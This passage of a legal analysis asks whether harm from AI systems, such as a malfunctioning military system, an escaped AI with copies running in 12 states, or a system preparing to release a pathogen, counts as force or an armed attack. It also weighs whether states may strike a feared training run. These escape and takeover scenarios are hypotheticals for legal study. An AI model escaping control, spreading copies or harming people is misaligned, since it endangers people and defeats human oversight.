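International lawyers distinguish subjective responsibility, under which a state breaks a rule only if it acted intentionally or at least negligently, from objective responsibility, under which the act and its effects are enough. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which lawyers largely accept as customary law, leave the standard to depend on the particular rule. Neither Article 2(4) nor Article 51 mentions intention.

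Whether an accident breaches the ban on force is a separate question from whether it gives the victim state a right to use force in self-defence. If the accident does breach the ban, the responsible state owes reparation, and the victim may take countermeasures to obtain it.

### Three kinds of intent

Lawyers who say that force must be intentional may mean quite different things, as Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force*, points out. Russell Buchan, a professor of international law at the University of Reading, separates three versions of the requirement:

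- Specific intent: the state means to hit a particular target in another state, and hits it.
- Hostile intent: the state means to use force against a particular state, whatever it then hits there.
- General intent: the state means to use force against somebody, wherever the effects occur.

Suppose state A has a missile meant for an airbase in state B. The table shows the result under each version, and under objective responsibility, for three things that can go wrong. The last row assumes that A caused the harm in the legal sense.

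| What the ban on force requires | The missile hits a village in B | The missile hits state C | The missile launches by malfunction and hits B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific intent | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Hostile intent | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| General intent | Breach | Breach | No breach |
| Objective responsibility | Breach | Breach | Breach |

The feared AI catastrophe belongs in the same category as a malfunction. Engineers start a training run on purpose, but they do not intend to use force against anyone, so even general intent is missing. A government that wants to call the result a use of force has to argue for objective responsibility, or at least for a standard such as negligence.

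### The case for requiring intent

Buchan says that most writers think a state must use force intentionally to breach Article 2(4), and that those who have looked at the point closely tend to require hostile intent. Olivier Corten argues that the provision presupposes a state using force to make another state do something or refrain from it. Christian Henderson also considers intention essential. Erin Pobjie is more cautious. According to *Drones Over Europe*, a 2026 Just Security article on unintended harm between states, she thinks the text strongly suggests that the state must at least intend its action, but neither requires nor excludes an intended effect. On her reading, a deliberate strike that goes astray could be a breach, but a missile that launches itself probably could not.

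The Charter's wording gives these writers some support. Article 2(4) bans force "against" a state and in "international relations", and both phrases fit deliberate acts between governments better than accidents. Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* adds the argument that the ban exists to deter governments from choosing force as a policy. A government that causes harm by accident has made no such choice, so there was no decision to deter.

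Other arguments for requiring intent rely on related rules. The Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, the forerunner of Article 2(4), renounced war as an instrument of national policy, and a state can hardly adopt a policy by accident. The rule against intervention requires coercion, which Henderson thinks is inherently intentional, and the Nicaragua judgment described force as a particularly obvious form of coercive intervention. Article 2(4) also bans threats and uses of force in the same sentence, and a threat must be intentional.

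Buchan rejects all three comparisons. The Charter's drafters deliberately replaced "war" with the wider word "force". The rule against intervention concerns coercion, while the ban on force concerns violence, which can occur without coercion. The Charter prohibits threats and uses of force separately, so one may require intention even if the other does not. These replies are sound but limited.

The word "against" remains unexplained, however, and Buchan says that the text gives no clue either way. A missile that lands on a state's territory may be "against" that territory in the plain physical sense, whether or not anyone meant it to land there.

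### Objective responsibility and causation

Buchan bases his own argument mainly on states' published statements about cyber operations. None of the statements he surveyed requires intention or negligence for a breach. Australia and New Zealand count effects that a state "intended or reasonably expected", and the African Union refers to expected effects. Because Australia and New Zealand treat expectation as an alternative to intention, Buchan concludes that a state can use force without intending to.

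Just Security's article on unintended harm draws a less certain conclusion from many states' silence. These states may think intention is irrelevant, be reserving their position, or have found the requirement too obvious to mention. The article concludes that the law is unclear. That is probably the safest description for a legal adviser to use, although the Australian and New Zealand wording favours Buchan's view.

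He also gives practical reasons for not requiring intention. If intention were necessary, a state could escape responsibility when its automated air defences shot down the wrong aircraft, or when a system built to protect its own networks malfunctioned and attacked another country's networks. The victim would lose the protection of Article 2(4) because of how the other state's software behaved. It would also have to prove what the other government intended, which is difficult even when no computer is involved.

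Buchan relies on factual and legal causation to stop objective responsibility from covering every mishap. Factual causation requires that the harm would not have happened "but for" the state's conduct. This is usually easy to show. For example, a drone could not have crashed if the state had not launched it. Legal causation requires a close enough link between the conduct and the harm to make it fair to hold the state responsible.

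States and courts have used several tests for legal causation. Norway considers how directly the effects follow from an operation, while the United States considers whether the operation "proximately" results in them. Buchan thinks the directness test excludes too much and the proximity test is too vague. He prefers a test of reasonable foreseeability, under which causation is established if a reasonable state in the same position would have foreseen that the forcible effects would occur in the ordinary course of events.

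If a state flies a surveillance drone into a predicted storm and the drone crashes on people in another country, the state has used force against that country. It has not used force if the forecast was good and freak weather brought the drone down. A state that deploys an AI system without adequate training and testing can foresee almost anything the system then does. When a hacker redirects the system to a new target, the state is responsible if it should have expected such interference, but a highly sophisticated or unprecedented hack may break the chain of causation.

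Under a foreseeability test, unlike a negligence test, reasonable precautions do not excuse a state if the harm was still foreseeable. Buchan imagines a state planting a cyber weapon in a nuclear facility's isolated network, and a technician accidentally releasing it onto the internet. The state is responsible for the damage elsewhere even if it took reasonable steps to contain the code. The difference between the tests is smaller in his other examples, because he treats thorough testing as a reason to call a failure unforeseeable, and the same testing would also help a state defend itself against a charge of negligence.

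Just Security raises a more serious difficulty. Russia knows that Ukrainian defences sometimes deflect its drones towards other European countries. If foreseeability is enough, Russia might be using force against Romania whenever it launches drones at targets near the border, and Ukraine might be using force against the Baltic states when Russian jamming diverts its drones. Few governments seem to want that result. Buchan could reply that the harm must be foreseeable in the ordinary course of events, and that a small chance of deflection is not enough. But that test may also exclude many AI accidents.

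Buchan comes closest to discussing a loss of control. He considers software that a state sends to copy data from foreign networks, but that learns to delete data or shut networks down instead. He argues that a state that launches such a system without reasonable confidence in how it will behave should answer for any forcible effects. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, similarly argues that because AI is opaque, effects and foreseeability are better tests than states of mind.

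### Whether an armed attack requires intent

Even if Buchan is right about Article 2(4), an armed attack under Article 51 may still require intention. Marko Milanovic, Buchan's colleague at Reading, favours an objective ban on force but thinks an armed attack requires intention. He means only that one state's organs must have directed a hostile action against another state, whatever their motive.

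Katie Johnston argues the opposite in *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), the International Law Studies volume that also contains Buchan's article. She maintains that the definition of "armed attack" contains no element of fault or intention. In her view, the law on resort to force is not concerned with how or why somebody decided to use force, and AI is essentially a means of making or informing such decisions. A strike that a computer launches by mistake is therefore an armed attack if its scale and effects are grave enough, just as it would be if a general had made the mistake. Johnston expects the harder problems to fall under other rules, notably attribution, and does not think the law on force should change its own standards to solve them in advance.

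Most of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) share her view of intention. They applied it to a state that spies on another's computers and unexpectedly causes significant damage to critical infrastructure, and to a cyberattack on one state that spills over into a third. But they warned that the victim's response would have to be necessary, which would be a significant hurdle after an unintended attack. The effects must also have been reasonably foreseeable.

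The International Court of Justice has come closest to requiring intention in its *Oil Platforms* judgment (2003). During the Iran-Iraq war, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, in the Persian Gulf in October 1987, and a mine nearly sank the warship USS *Samuel B. Roberts* there in April 1988. The United States blamed Iran, claimed self-defence and destroyed Iranian oil platforms after each incident, and Iran sued.

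The Court doubted that Iran had attacked the United States in particular. A missile fired from more than 100 km away could not have been aimed at the *Sea Isle City*, only at some target in Kuwaiti waters. There was no evidence that mines allegedly laid by an Iranian vessel were "aimed specifically at the United States", or that whoever laid the mine that hit another tanker, the *Bridgeton*, had a "specific intention" of harming American ships (paragraph 64). The Court found that these incidents, even taken together, did not seem to be an armed attack on the United States.

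That passage has limits as a precedent. The Court also relied on the weakness of the evidence that Iran was responsible and on the gravity of the incidents. William Taft, then the State Department's legal adviser, objected that a victim need not prove that the attacker intended to harm it in particular. The Court also left open whether the mining of the *Samuel B. Roberts* could be enough by itself, without asking whether the mine was meant for an American ship (paragraph 72).

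But someone who lays mines in a shipping lane at least intends to damage ships. If the Court hesitated to find an armed attack on the United States because the weapons might have been aimed at somebody else, it would presumably hesitate more over a malfunction that nobody intended.

The Nicaragua judgment supports the same view slightly less strongly. The Court said it was difficult to decide whether the incursions into Honduras and Costa Rica were armed attacks because it lacked information about them, including "their possible motivations" (paragraph 231). Motivations would hardly matter if scale and effects were the whole test. Marques reads the judgment's "scale and effects" passage as excluding intention, but that passage is about gravity and does not discuss accidents. On balance, the Court's cases favour some requirement of intention, though it has never had to decide the point.

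### What victims of accidents have said and done

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Three Chinese citizens died and more than 20 people were injured. The United States said it had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency and had relied on outdated maps. The embassy had moved in 1996, but reviews of the maps in 1997 and 1998 had missed the move.

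China called an emergency meeting of the Security Council, where it accused NATO of violating its sovereignty and the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. It also suspended military contacts with the United States, which later compensated the victims and paid for the damage to the building. Milanovic notes that China did not use force or claim to have suffered an armed attack.

China did not invoke Article 2(4), even though the United States had meant to use force against Yugoslavia, and Henderson infers that the ban requires hostile intent. But China did call the bombing an attack and a breach of international law "whether deliberate or not", and Russia and Iraq said that it violated the Charter. Buchan thinks objective responsibility best explains these statements, though he accepts that they could also rest on general intent or negligence. The statements are weak evidence for his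 reading. A state can violate another's sovereignty or the protection of its embassy without intending to, so China's words fit those rules equally well, and Russia already regarded the whole NATO campaign as a breach of the Charter.

India's stray missile is a clearer test because nobody meant to fire it. On 9 March 2022 an unarmed Indian cruise missile flew about 120 km into Pakistan and came down near Mian Channu, damaging property but killing nobody. Two days later India said that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused the launch, and expressed regret. Pakistan protested against the violation of its airspace, summoned India's chargé d'affaires and demanded a joint investigation. Prime Minister Imran Khan said that Pakistan could have responded but had shown restraint. India held its own inquiry instead of a joint one and dismissed three air force officers.

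Khan's remark might imply that Pakistan had a right to respond, but he gave no legal basis for one. Pakistan's formal complaint was about its airspace and the safety of civil aviation. The missile was also unarmed and did little damage, so Pakistan's restraint is weaker evidence on whether an accident that kills hundreds can be an armed attack.

On 15 November 2022, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów during a heavy Russian bombardment of Ukraine. Poland put some military units on higher alert and summoned the Russian ambassador, but President Andrzej Duda said there was no evidence yet that Russia had launched the missile. The next day, after NATO concluded that it was probably a Ukrainian air defence missile, Duda said that nothing suggested an intentional attack on Poland. NATO's Secretary General, Jens Stoltenberg, said that Ukraine was not at fault and that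 Russia was responsible because of its war. Poland did not claim a right to use force against either country.

While the origin of the missile was still uncertain, Scott Anderson and Benjamin Wittes prepared a legal analysis of what Poland could do if it turned out to be Russian. *What If the Przewodów Tragedy Had Been Caused by a Russian Missile?* (Anderson and Wittes, 2022) concluded that even an accidental Russian strike would have violated Poland's sovereignty and obliged Russia to make reparation. To treat the strike as an armed attack, however, Poland would have needed reason to believe that Russia had acted intentionally, knowingly, or at least with a high degree of recklessness. Another article on Lawfare, the American site that published their analysis, accepts that indifference to harm in a third state may be enough for an armed attack, but argues that this should not have given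 Poland a right of self-defence in that case.

Later incidents follow much the same pattern. In May 2026 a drone with a 50 kg explosive charge hit a block of flats in the Romanian town of Galați and injured two people. Romania's president said the drone was Russian and suggested that Ukrainian air defences had knocked it off course. The Romanian military told the public that Romania had not been attacked. According to Just Security, no state accused Russia of breaching the ban on the use of force.

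In September 2025, after at least 19 Russian drones had entered its airspace, Poland told the Security Council that this was an "attack" and that there was "no doubt that this was not accidental", according to the German international law blog Völkerrechtsblog. Polish diplomats evidently thought that the charge required intention, or at least that it sounded stronger with it. IFHV's *Russia’s Drone Incursion into Poland* (2025), by contrast, concludes that the incursion breached the ban on force whether or not Russia intended it.

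Governments have political reasons to keep quiet after an accident. Romania and Poland did not want a war with Russia, and China had little to gain from one with NATO, so their silence does not prove that they thought they had no right to respond. Still, none of these victims claimed to have suffered an armed attack, so a lawyer arguing that an accident can be one cannot cite them in support.

### Striking back once the accident is over

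The requirement of necessity explains much of this restraint, whether or not an armed attack must be intentional. When a stray missile has landed and the state that fired it has no plans to fire another, using force would not prevent another strike. It would be a reprisal, and states may not carry out armed reprisals in peacetime. Milanovic writes of Przewodów that even if an armed attack required no intention, Poland would have had no need to use force after an accidental spillover.

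Johnston and Milanovic would therefore give the same advice after most accidents. Their disagreement matters when the harm is continuing or likely to recur, and milder steps have failed. Such cases are easier to imagine with AI, because a malfunctioning program, unlike a stray missile, can keep attacking for days while its operators look for a way to stop it.

Some protective measures do not depend on Article 51. A state may, for example, shoot down a stray drone over its own territory or block hostile traffic on its own networks.

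A state can also become at fault after an accident has begun. Buchan notes that hostile intent may exist when forcible effects are virtually certain, even if the state does not desire them. Suppose a government learns that its system is attacking another country, can switch it off, and leaves it running. The malfunction was an accident, but the continued attack is hard to call an accident. The victim should therefore tell the other government what is happening and ask it to stop the system. The request may end the harm, and a refusal would be evidence of intent.

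### Whether the arguments cover a company's system

Buchan and Johnston both write about states that use AI in connection with force. Buchan's examples are military drones, air defences and cyber tools that states send into foreign networks or use to protect their own. Neither article covers the different case of a company that trains a commercial AI system, so an adviser should not quote either as if it did.

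Buchan first applies the rules of attribution, which decide whose conduct counts as a state's, and then considers what the state's conduct caused. If only a company has acted, there is no state conduct to assess for causation. Objective responsibility removes the need to prove a state's intention, but a state must still have done something.

A claimant might answer that the host state licensed the company, supplied its electricity or declined to stop it, and that the disaster would not have happened otherwise. This could satisfy the "but for" test, but it would also make licensing a chemical plant a potential use of force, which no state appears to accept. Buchan's fairness argument is also weaker here. A state that permits a business on its own soil may be careless and may breach other duties, but it has not mounted an operation against anyone or chosen to impose the risks of one on a foreign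 country, as it would by sending an armed drone across a border.

Johnston's argument has a similar limit. If a state uses AI to decide to resort to force, a mistaken decision can produce an armed attack even when nobody is at fault. But a company's product that runs out of control has not made a decision on a state's behalf. Her argument removes one objection to calling an event an armed attack, but somebody must still show that the event was a use of force.

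The claimant's best reply is probably to argue recklessness. AI developers have heard the warnings, and some of them put the risk of catastrophe well above zero. A government that itself ran a project with a 10% chance of killing everyone could hardly call the result unforeseeable in the everyday sense. It might still argue that an outcome with a 10% chance does not happen "in the ordinary course of events", as Buchan's test requires. But Buchan's view that states should not deploy systems whose behaviour they cannot predict supports the claimant. Anderson and Wittes also help the claimant, because they would accept a high degree of recklessness as enough for an armed attack.

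Recklessness would thus help most against a state-run project. Even then, it could only connect the state with harm that has occurred. A disaster that a reasonable government would foresee may still not have happened, so the question of timing remains for the feared training run.

### The two systems that have killed people

The military system that malfunctioned and hit another state's air traffic control is the kind of case Buchan had in mind. The host state did not breach the ban on force under any of the three intent requirements, because it never meant to use force abroad. It did breach the ban under objective responsibility if the malfunction was reasonably foreseeable. The injured state should ask for the test records, because a host state that refuses to produce them will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the failure.

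If the system has stopped attacking, bombing its command centre would be unlawful on either view of intention. The injured state can demand reparation and proof that the fault has been repaired. If the system is still attacking, the injured state should block the traffic and call on the host state to shut the system down. The dispute over intention becomes decisive only if both fail. Johnston and most of the Tallinn experts could then accept a limited strike on the command centre, assuming that 60 deaths are grave enough. Milanovic could accept one only if the host state had knowingly let the attack continue.

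The escaped system has killed more people, but it is a weaker case for treating the accident as an armed attack by a state. No state built or deployed it. No government intended the harm, which rules out an armed attack for those who require intention, and there is no state conduct to which Buchan's objective test could apply. The acting state has a stronger claim of necessity than it would after a stray missile, because copies are still running in 12 states and could kill again. But before it could lawfully bomb the rented machines, it would also have to show that one of those states is responsible for the system, or that an armed attack can come from someone other than a state.

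## Whether a state may act before any harm has occurred

Even if an AI catastrophe could count as an armed attack, the feared training run has not yet harmed anyone. A government that wants to bomb it within the 90 days needs a right to use force in advance. The International Court of Justice left open whether such a right exists in the Nicaragua case and again in 2005, when it ruled on Uganda's military operations in the Congo. Uganda's high command had justified those operations largely by citing future security needs. The Court said that Article 51 does not allow force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond the article's strict limits (paragraph 148).

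### Three positions on timing

On the strictest reading of the words "if an armed attack occurs", a state may use force only once an attack has begun. According to *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* (Deeks, 2015), the American scholar Louis Henkin defended this rule because an actual attack is a clear event that a government can prove and cannot easily invent. The rule still allows a state to act before it suffers damage, because an attack can begin before it does any harm, as when a missile is in flight. Ian Brownlie, who also defended the rule, accepted that a state might intercept an approaching fleet on the high seas if the fleet's government had announced that it would attack.

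The second position also allows force against an imminent attack, and its supporters rely on the *Caroline* incident. In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Canada were using the *Caroline*, an American steamboat, to bring men and supplies across the Niagara River. British forces crossed to the American side at night, set the boat on fire and let it drift towards the falls. At least one American died. Britain pleaded self-defence, and Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, replied that it would have to show a need that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

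The Caroline incident is an odd basis for a right to strike first. The rebels had already taken up arms, so Britain was not predicting a conflict, and no general treaty banned war in 1837. But the Nuremberg and Tokyo tribunals both cited Webster's formula after the Second World War, and the Nuremberg judges used it to reject the claim that Germany had invaded Norway to forestall an Allied landing. Many lawyers treat Israel's attack on the Egyptian air force in June 1967 as the model case, because Egypt had massed troops on the border and closed the Straits of Tiran. In 2004 a panel advising the UN Secretary-General endorsed force against an imminent attack if no other means would deflect it and the response was proportionate.

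In *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, which concerns self-defence, Roscini (2026) regards even this right as debated. If it exists, he would limit it to an attack that is unavoidable and so close that there is no time to try anything else.

Under a third position, an attack that is months away can count as imminent if the victim is about to lose its last effective chance to stop it. The American scholar Michael Schmitt set out the best-known version of this test. He required that the adversary be able to attack and have decided to do so, that the attack be almost certain, and that the victim would lose the chance to defend itself effectively if it did not act now.

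Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, brought similar ideas closer to government policy with a set of principles that he published in 2012. He wrote them for attacks by non-state actors such as terrorist groups. Under the eighth principle, whether an attack is imminent depends on all the circumstances, including:

- how immediate the threat is;
- how probable the attack is;
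- whether it belongs to a continuing pattern of attacks;
- how much harm it would probably do;
- whether the state is likely to have a later chance to act effectively with less harm to others.

A state need not know where an attack will happen, but it must have a reasonable and objective basis for concluding that one is imminent. The United States used much the same criteria in 2016, and Britain and Australia adopted them in 2017.

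Critics replied that Bethlehem had given the legal opinions of powerful states priority over the practice of all states. Kevin Jon Heller makes a similar complaint about the last-chance test in Opinio Juris' *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (2025). He counts the United States, Britain, Australia and probably Israel in favour, and the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement against, because their ministers declared in 2019 that Article 51 is restrictive and that nobody should rewrite or reinterpret it. Such declarations may hide differences between members. India, for example, described its air strike on a militant camp in Pakistan that year as pre-emptive. Even so, four states are a very small basis for a customary rule, and an adviser should treat the last-chance test as a proposal that a few important states support.

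None of the three positions allows preventive force. Deeks defines it as force against a serious future threat of attack when nobody knows when or where the attack may come. She also applies the term when there is no credible evidence that the adversary has both the capacity and the intent to attack. Roscini finds no basis for preventive force in Article 51 or general state practice. Governments and scholars use "anticipatory", "pre-emptive" and "preventive" inconsistently, so an adviser should ignore the label and ask what evidence there is that a particular adversary has decided to attack.

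### Strikes on feared weapons programmes

The closest precedents for bombing a technology project are attacks on nuclear facilities. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nearly finished reactor near Baghdad that Israel believed Iraq would use to make nuclear weapons. Israel claimed anticipatory self-defence. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487, as Schmitt notes in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense*. The Council called the raid a "clear violation" of the Charter and considered Iraq entitled to redress.

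According to Deeks, governments did not believe that Iraq's programme had become a tangible threat to use force, let alone a threat of imminent attack. The British representative, using Webster's language, told the Council that there had been no instant or overwhelming necessity. The Council did not decide whether a state may ever strike first, but its members did not accept that a feared capability was enough to justify a strike.

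Israel bombed another reactor in September 2007, near al-Kibar in Syria, and hardly any government objected. The Caroline formula cannot explain this, because Syria was still some way from producing even the material for a weapon. Deeks suggests that governments may have become more tolerant of early action against nuclear weapons in unpredictable hands. She also points out that Syria had built its reactor in secret, probably with North Korean help, whereas Iraq had let international inspectors visit Osirak. The silence is weak evidence of a new legal rule, because Israel did not publicly admit the raid until 2018 and other governments therefore had no Israeli legal argument to accept or reject at the time.

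On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and missile programmes and killed people who worked on them. Danon and Sa'ar (2025), in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, told the Security Council that this had been the "last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. They used the third position's phrase but did not cite Article 51. They relied on much more than a feared capability, citing the hundreds of missiles that Iran had fired at Israel in 2024 and a recent statement in which Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, called Israel a tumour that would be eradicated. Israel's deputy attorney general, Gilad Noam, also told the Council that the threat was "one that Iran intended to carry out", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces immediate threat, Operation Rising Lion was last resort* (2025).

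The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. In the *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2025), the American diplomat Dorothy Shea invoked the collective self-defence of Israel. She described the danger as Iran "obtaining and using" a nuclear weapon, and argued that it would be catastrophically dangerous to assume that Iran would not use one. Her argument, like Israel's, depended on a claim about what Iran would do with the technology.

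Other governments were divided. The Non-Aligned states "categorically" condemned the Israeli attack, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Striking Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2025), an open letter by legal scholars. Iran called "pre-emptive self-defence" a false pretence in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025). Its complaint also cited the Osirak resolution, according to The New Region's *Iran urges UN to 'condemn' Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025). G7 leaders affirmed Israel's right to defend itself but did not endorse the last-chance test or any other legal theory.

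The case also raised questions about the test itself. In 2022 Schmitt rejected Russia's claim that it invaded Ukraine in self-defence, and listed an existing capability to attack as an essential condition. Iran had no nuclear weapon in June 2025. Schmitt now thought the condition could reasonably be met if a state was likely to acquire the capability soon, because Iran could assemble a weapon quickly and in secret and then store it underground. Heller asks how soon is soon enough, and whether a state with weaker bombs may strike earlier than one that can destroy a bunker. These are fair questions, and they would be even harder to answer for AI, because experts disagree about what capabilities would make a system dangerous.

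On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a larger scale, and killed Khamenei. Both governments invoked Article 51 in letters to the Council, as Meletis (2026) reports in *At the UN the attack on Iran*. In the *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), the American ambassador, Michael Waltz, called the operation the latest stage of a continuing armed conflict. The State Department's Legal Adviser developed this argument in an April statement, which the Jewish Virtual Library reproduces as *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". In his view, Iran's earlier attacks had started an armed conflict that never ended, so Washington did not need to show that a new attack was imminent.

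Lawfire's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) also presents this argument, and cites Brian Egan, a legal adviser in the Obama administration. But Egan was talking about conflicts with armed groups, and the Trump administration's Legal Adviser extended the point to states. According to Just Security, most international law experts think the United States had no right of self-defence, because Iran had not attacked it and no attack was both decided upon and imminent.

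Western governments were more reserved. France, Germany and Britain urged Iran to negotiate and avoided calling the strikes unlawful, while Australia's prime minister supported action to keep Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon. Davit Khachatryan criticises these reactions in the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*. He argues that force against an expected capability has "no limiting principle", because any powerful state can believe a neighbour might one day become a threat.

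A government that wanted to bomb an AI project could cite these reactions as a sign that some states now tolerate early action, but it would have trouble using the same legal arguments. The American theory of a continuing conflict requires earlier attacks, and none preceded the company's training run. Israel's last-chance argument relied on an enemy that had repeatedly promised to destroy it.

### The training run in numbers

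Expected deaths are irrelevant under all three positions, whether one uses the acting state's estimate of 800 million or the company's estimate of 8 million.

Under the strict position, no attack has begun. The 90-day deadline is the date on which a company expects to finish a product, so it is poor evidence of imminence under the Caroline formula. It also leaves a good deal of time for deliberation. The catastrophe does not meet Roscini's requirement that the event be unavoidable, since the acting state's own experts give it only a 10% probability.

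The last-chance test is more promising, because a finished system might spread to places that no missile could reach. The acting state would still have to explain why this is its last chance. Early in the 90 days, it could negotiate, go to the Security Council or try to corrupt the training data. Near the end, it could argue that those options had failed, which might make this part of its case strong. But Schmitt's version also requires near certainty that an attack will come and a decision to launch it, and nobody has made that decision when a company has only decided to train a model.

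The Bethlehem principles come closest to using expected deaths, because they list both the probability of an attack and its likely scale. Deeks reports that Abraham Sofaer, a former State Department legal adviser, proposed similar factors. A claimant could multiply probability by scale and argue that a small chance of an enormous harm is as serious as a large chance of a smaller one. This is a reasonable way to set priorities for public policy, but Bethlehem and Sofaer were assessing the probability that an adversary would strike. The 10% estimate is the probability that a machine will escape its makers' control, so it cannot simply be substituted for the probability of an attack.

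Timing is less of a problem in the other scenarios. The escaped system has already killed 400 people and is still running, so if this is an armed attack at all, it is a continuing one. The hostile system is the strongest case for imminence, because investigators can see it preparing to release a pathogen. If a government were making the same preparations, supporters of the Caroline formula would probably accept force as a last resort.

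### Whether extreme stakes should relax imminence

A claimant can respond that lawyers designed these tests for harms that a state could survive. Christopher Greenwood, later a judge of the International Court of Justice, argued that a threatened attack with weapons of mass destruction can reasonably count as imminent when a conventional one would not, because the consequences of waiting are extreme and a government cannot effectively protect its population once the attack has been launched. The State Department's Legal Adviser went further in his 2026 statement, arguing that the last effective opportunity to prevent a nuclear attack may come before the adversary has a nuclear weapon, and that self-defence would be futile if a state could not act then.

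This reasoning seems even stronger for a catastrophe that would leave nobody to defend. Deterrence, which may keep a government from firing a missile, cannot work on a malfunctioning system. Lawyers should admit that a rule forbidding force until it would be useless is a bad rule if the danger is real.

Both men assumed an enemy, though. According to Deeks, Greenwood also required evidence that the adversary possesses the weapons and intends to use them. The Legal Adviser wrote about a "self-avowedly hostile actor". They would use the size of the harm to justify acting earlier against a hostile state, which is a smaller change than allowing force where there is no hostility.

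A "right to self-preservation" would fit the fear of AI better. Just Security discusses it as a framework that may emerge after the 2026 strikes. Under this framework, ordinary legal rules could not stop a state from protecting itself against an existential threat. Such a right would not require an attacker. The existing plea of necessity does not require one either, but it has its own conditions. But the right to self-preservation is an alternative to present law. The International Court of Justice came closest to it in 1996, when it could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" that threatened its survival. Even then, the judges assumed that the state had a right of self-defence.

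Relaxing the rule for extreme stakes would also allow any state with a frightening estimate to use force. A one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies comes to 8,000 expected deaths, more than twice the number killed on 11 September 2001. A government could easily produce an estimate of that size for a rival's virus laboratory or nuclear arsenal. The host state could do the same for the acting state's AI projects, and each would then have a right to bomb the other.

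Setting a higher threshold would not solve the problem, because the probability is a matter of judgment. Even a neutral expert who trusted both sides equally would have to choose how to combine their estimates, and a legal right to bomb another country should not depend on that choice. The ordinary average of 10% and 0.1% is about 5%, or 404 million expected deaths. The geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for estimates that differ by large factors, is 1%, or 80 million.

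If bombing the company carried a 1% chance of a nuclear war that killed a billion people, the strike itself would cause 10 million expected deaths. That is far below the acting state's estimate for the training run but above the company's. The comparison assumes that the strike would remove the danger. If the company rebuilt elsewhere, or the host state moved the work to a secret military site, the benefit would be smaller.

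Grimal and Pollard, in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, hope that better prediction could justify earlier action. They imagine an AI system in 2021 that foresees a grave threat in 2029 and calculates every move in between. It could then judge whether force would be the last resort in 2029, and act in 2021 if this would cause less harm. They concede that the law does not generally allow this at present. They compare the system to a chess engine, which knows all the rules of its game. But experts evidently lack such knowledge about a training run, since they disagree about it by a factor of 100.

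Heller opposes the last-chance test because it invites honest mistakes and, more often in his view, pretexts. He sympathises with the complaint that making a state suffer the first attack is absurd, but he answers that a rule can be absurd and still be the law until states change it. That seems right, so a government convinced by the 10% estimate should try to persuade other governments to change the rule.

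### When the defender is wrong

A state can also strike because it has misunderstood the facts. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. According to the RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021), the United States argued that the ship had acted in self-defence because of what its commander believed. The two states settled, as the BESA Center's *International Law and the Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* notes, so the Court never decided whether an honest and reasonable belief is enough for self-defence.

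Marko Milanovic points out that Britain, France, Germany, Brazil and several other states seemed to accept the American view of mistakes in 1988. He tentatively suggests that an honest and objectively reasonable mistake might excuse a state, but only in on-the-spot reactions that meet Webster's formula. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* also judges a defender's decision by the information available at the time.

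Other authority gives an adviser reason not to assume that a reasonable mistake makes a strike lawful. In 1904 the Russian navy fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea that it had mistaken for Japanese torpedo boats. A commission of inquiry found the firing unjustifiable, even though it did not find the Russian commander negligent. In the *Oil Platforms* case the International Court of Justice said that the requirement of necessity in self-defence is "strict and objective" and leaves the defending state no discretion (paragraph 73). Article 51 itself refers to an armed attack that "occurs", and that wording is difficult to extend to an imagined one.

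Governments may soon leave some of these decisions to AI systems that respond to incoming attacks faster than people can. If such a system fires at a harmless ship, its government could hardly call the mistake reasonable unless it had trained the system on good data and tested it both in realistic conditions and against hacking. States should demand more caution than this minimum, because a mistake could start a war. A government that relies on an AI system to forecast the danger of a foreign training run should check the forecast just as thoroughly, since a third state might have poisoned the data to provoke a strike.

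Even a generous rule on mistakes would hardly help the acting state in the case of the training run. The crew of the *Vincennes* believed that an aircraft was about to attack them. The acting state believes, perhaps correctly, that there is a 10% chance of an accident, but it does not believe that anyone is attacking. It also has up to 90 days to ask for an inspection, show its evidence to the host state and examine the company's reasons for its lower estimate, so it cannot expect the leniency that Milanovic would give to a captain with minutes to decide.

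It might also be impossible to find out afterwards who was right. The Pentagon admitted its mistake about the airliner within about 12 hours, but if a missile destroys an unfinished AI system, nobody can observe what the system would have done. Even a training run that ended safely would not refute the acting state's experts, who expected a safe outcome nine times out of ten. Other governments would have to judge the strike by the evidence behind the estimate. Deeks expects them to demand such evidence from any state that strikes first. The CIA provided it after the raid on al-Kibar. The acting state should assume that it will have to publish its experts' reasoning, including that of experts who thought the risk was low.

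## When the host state answers for what an AI system does

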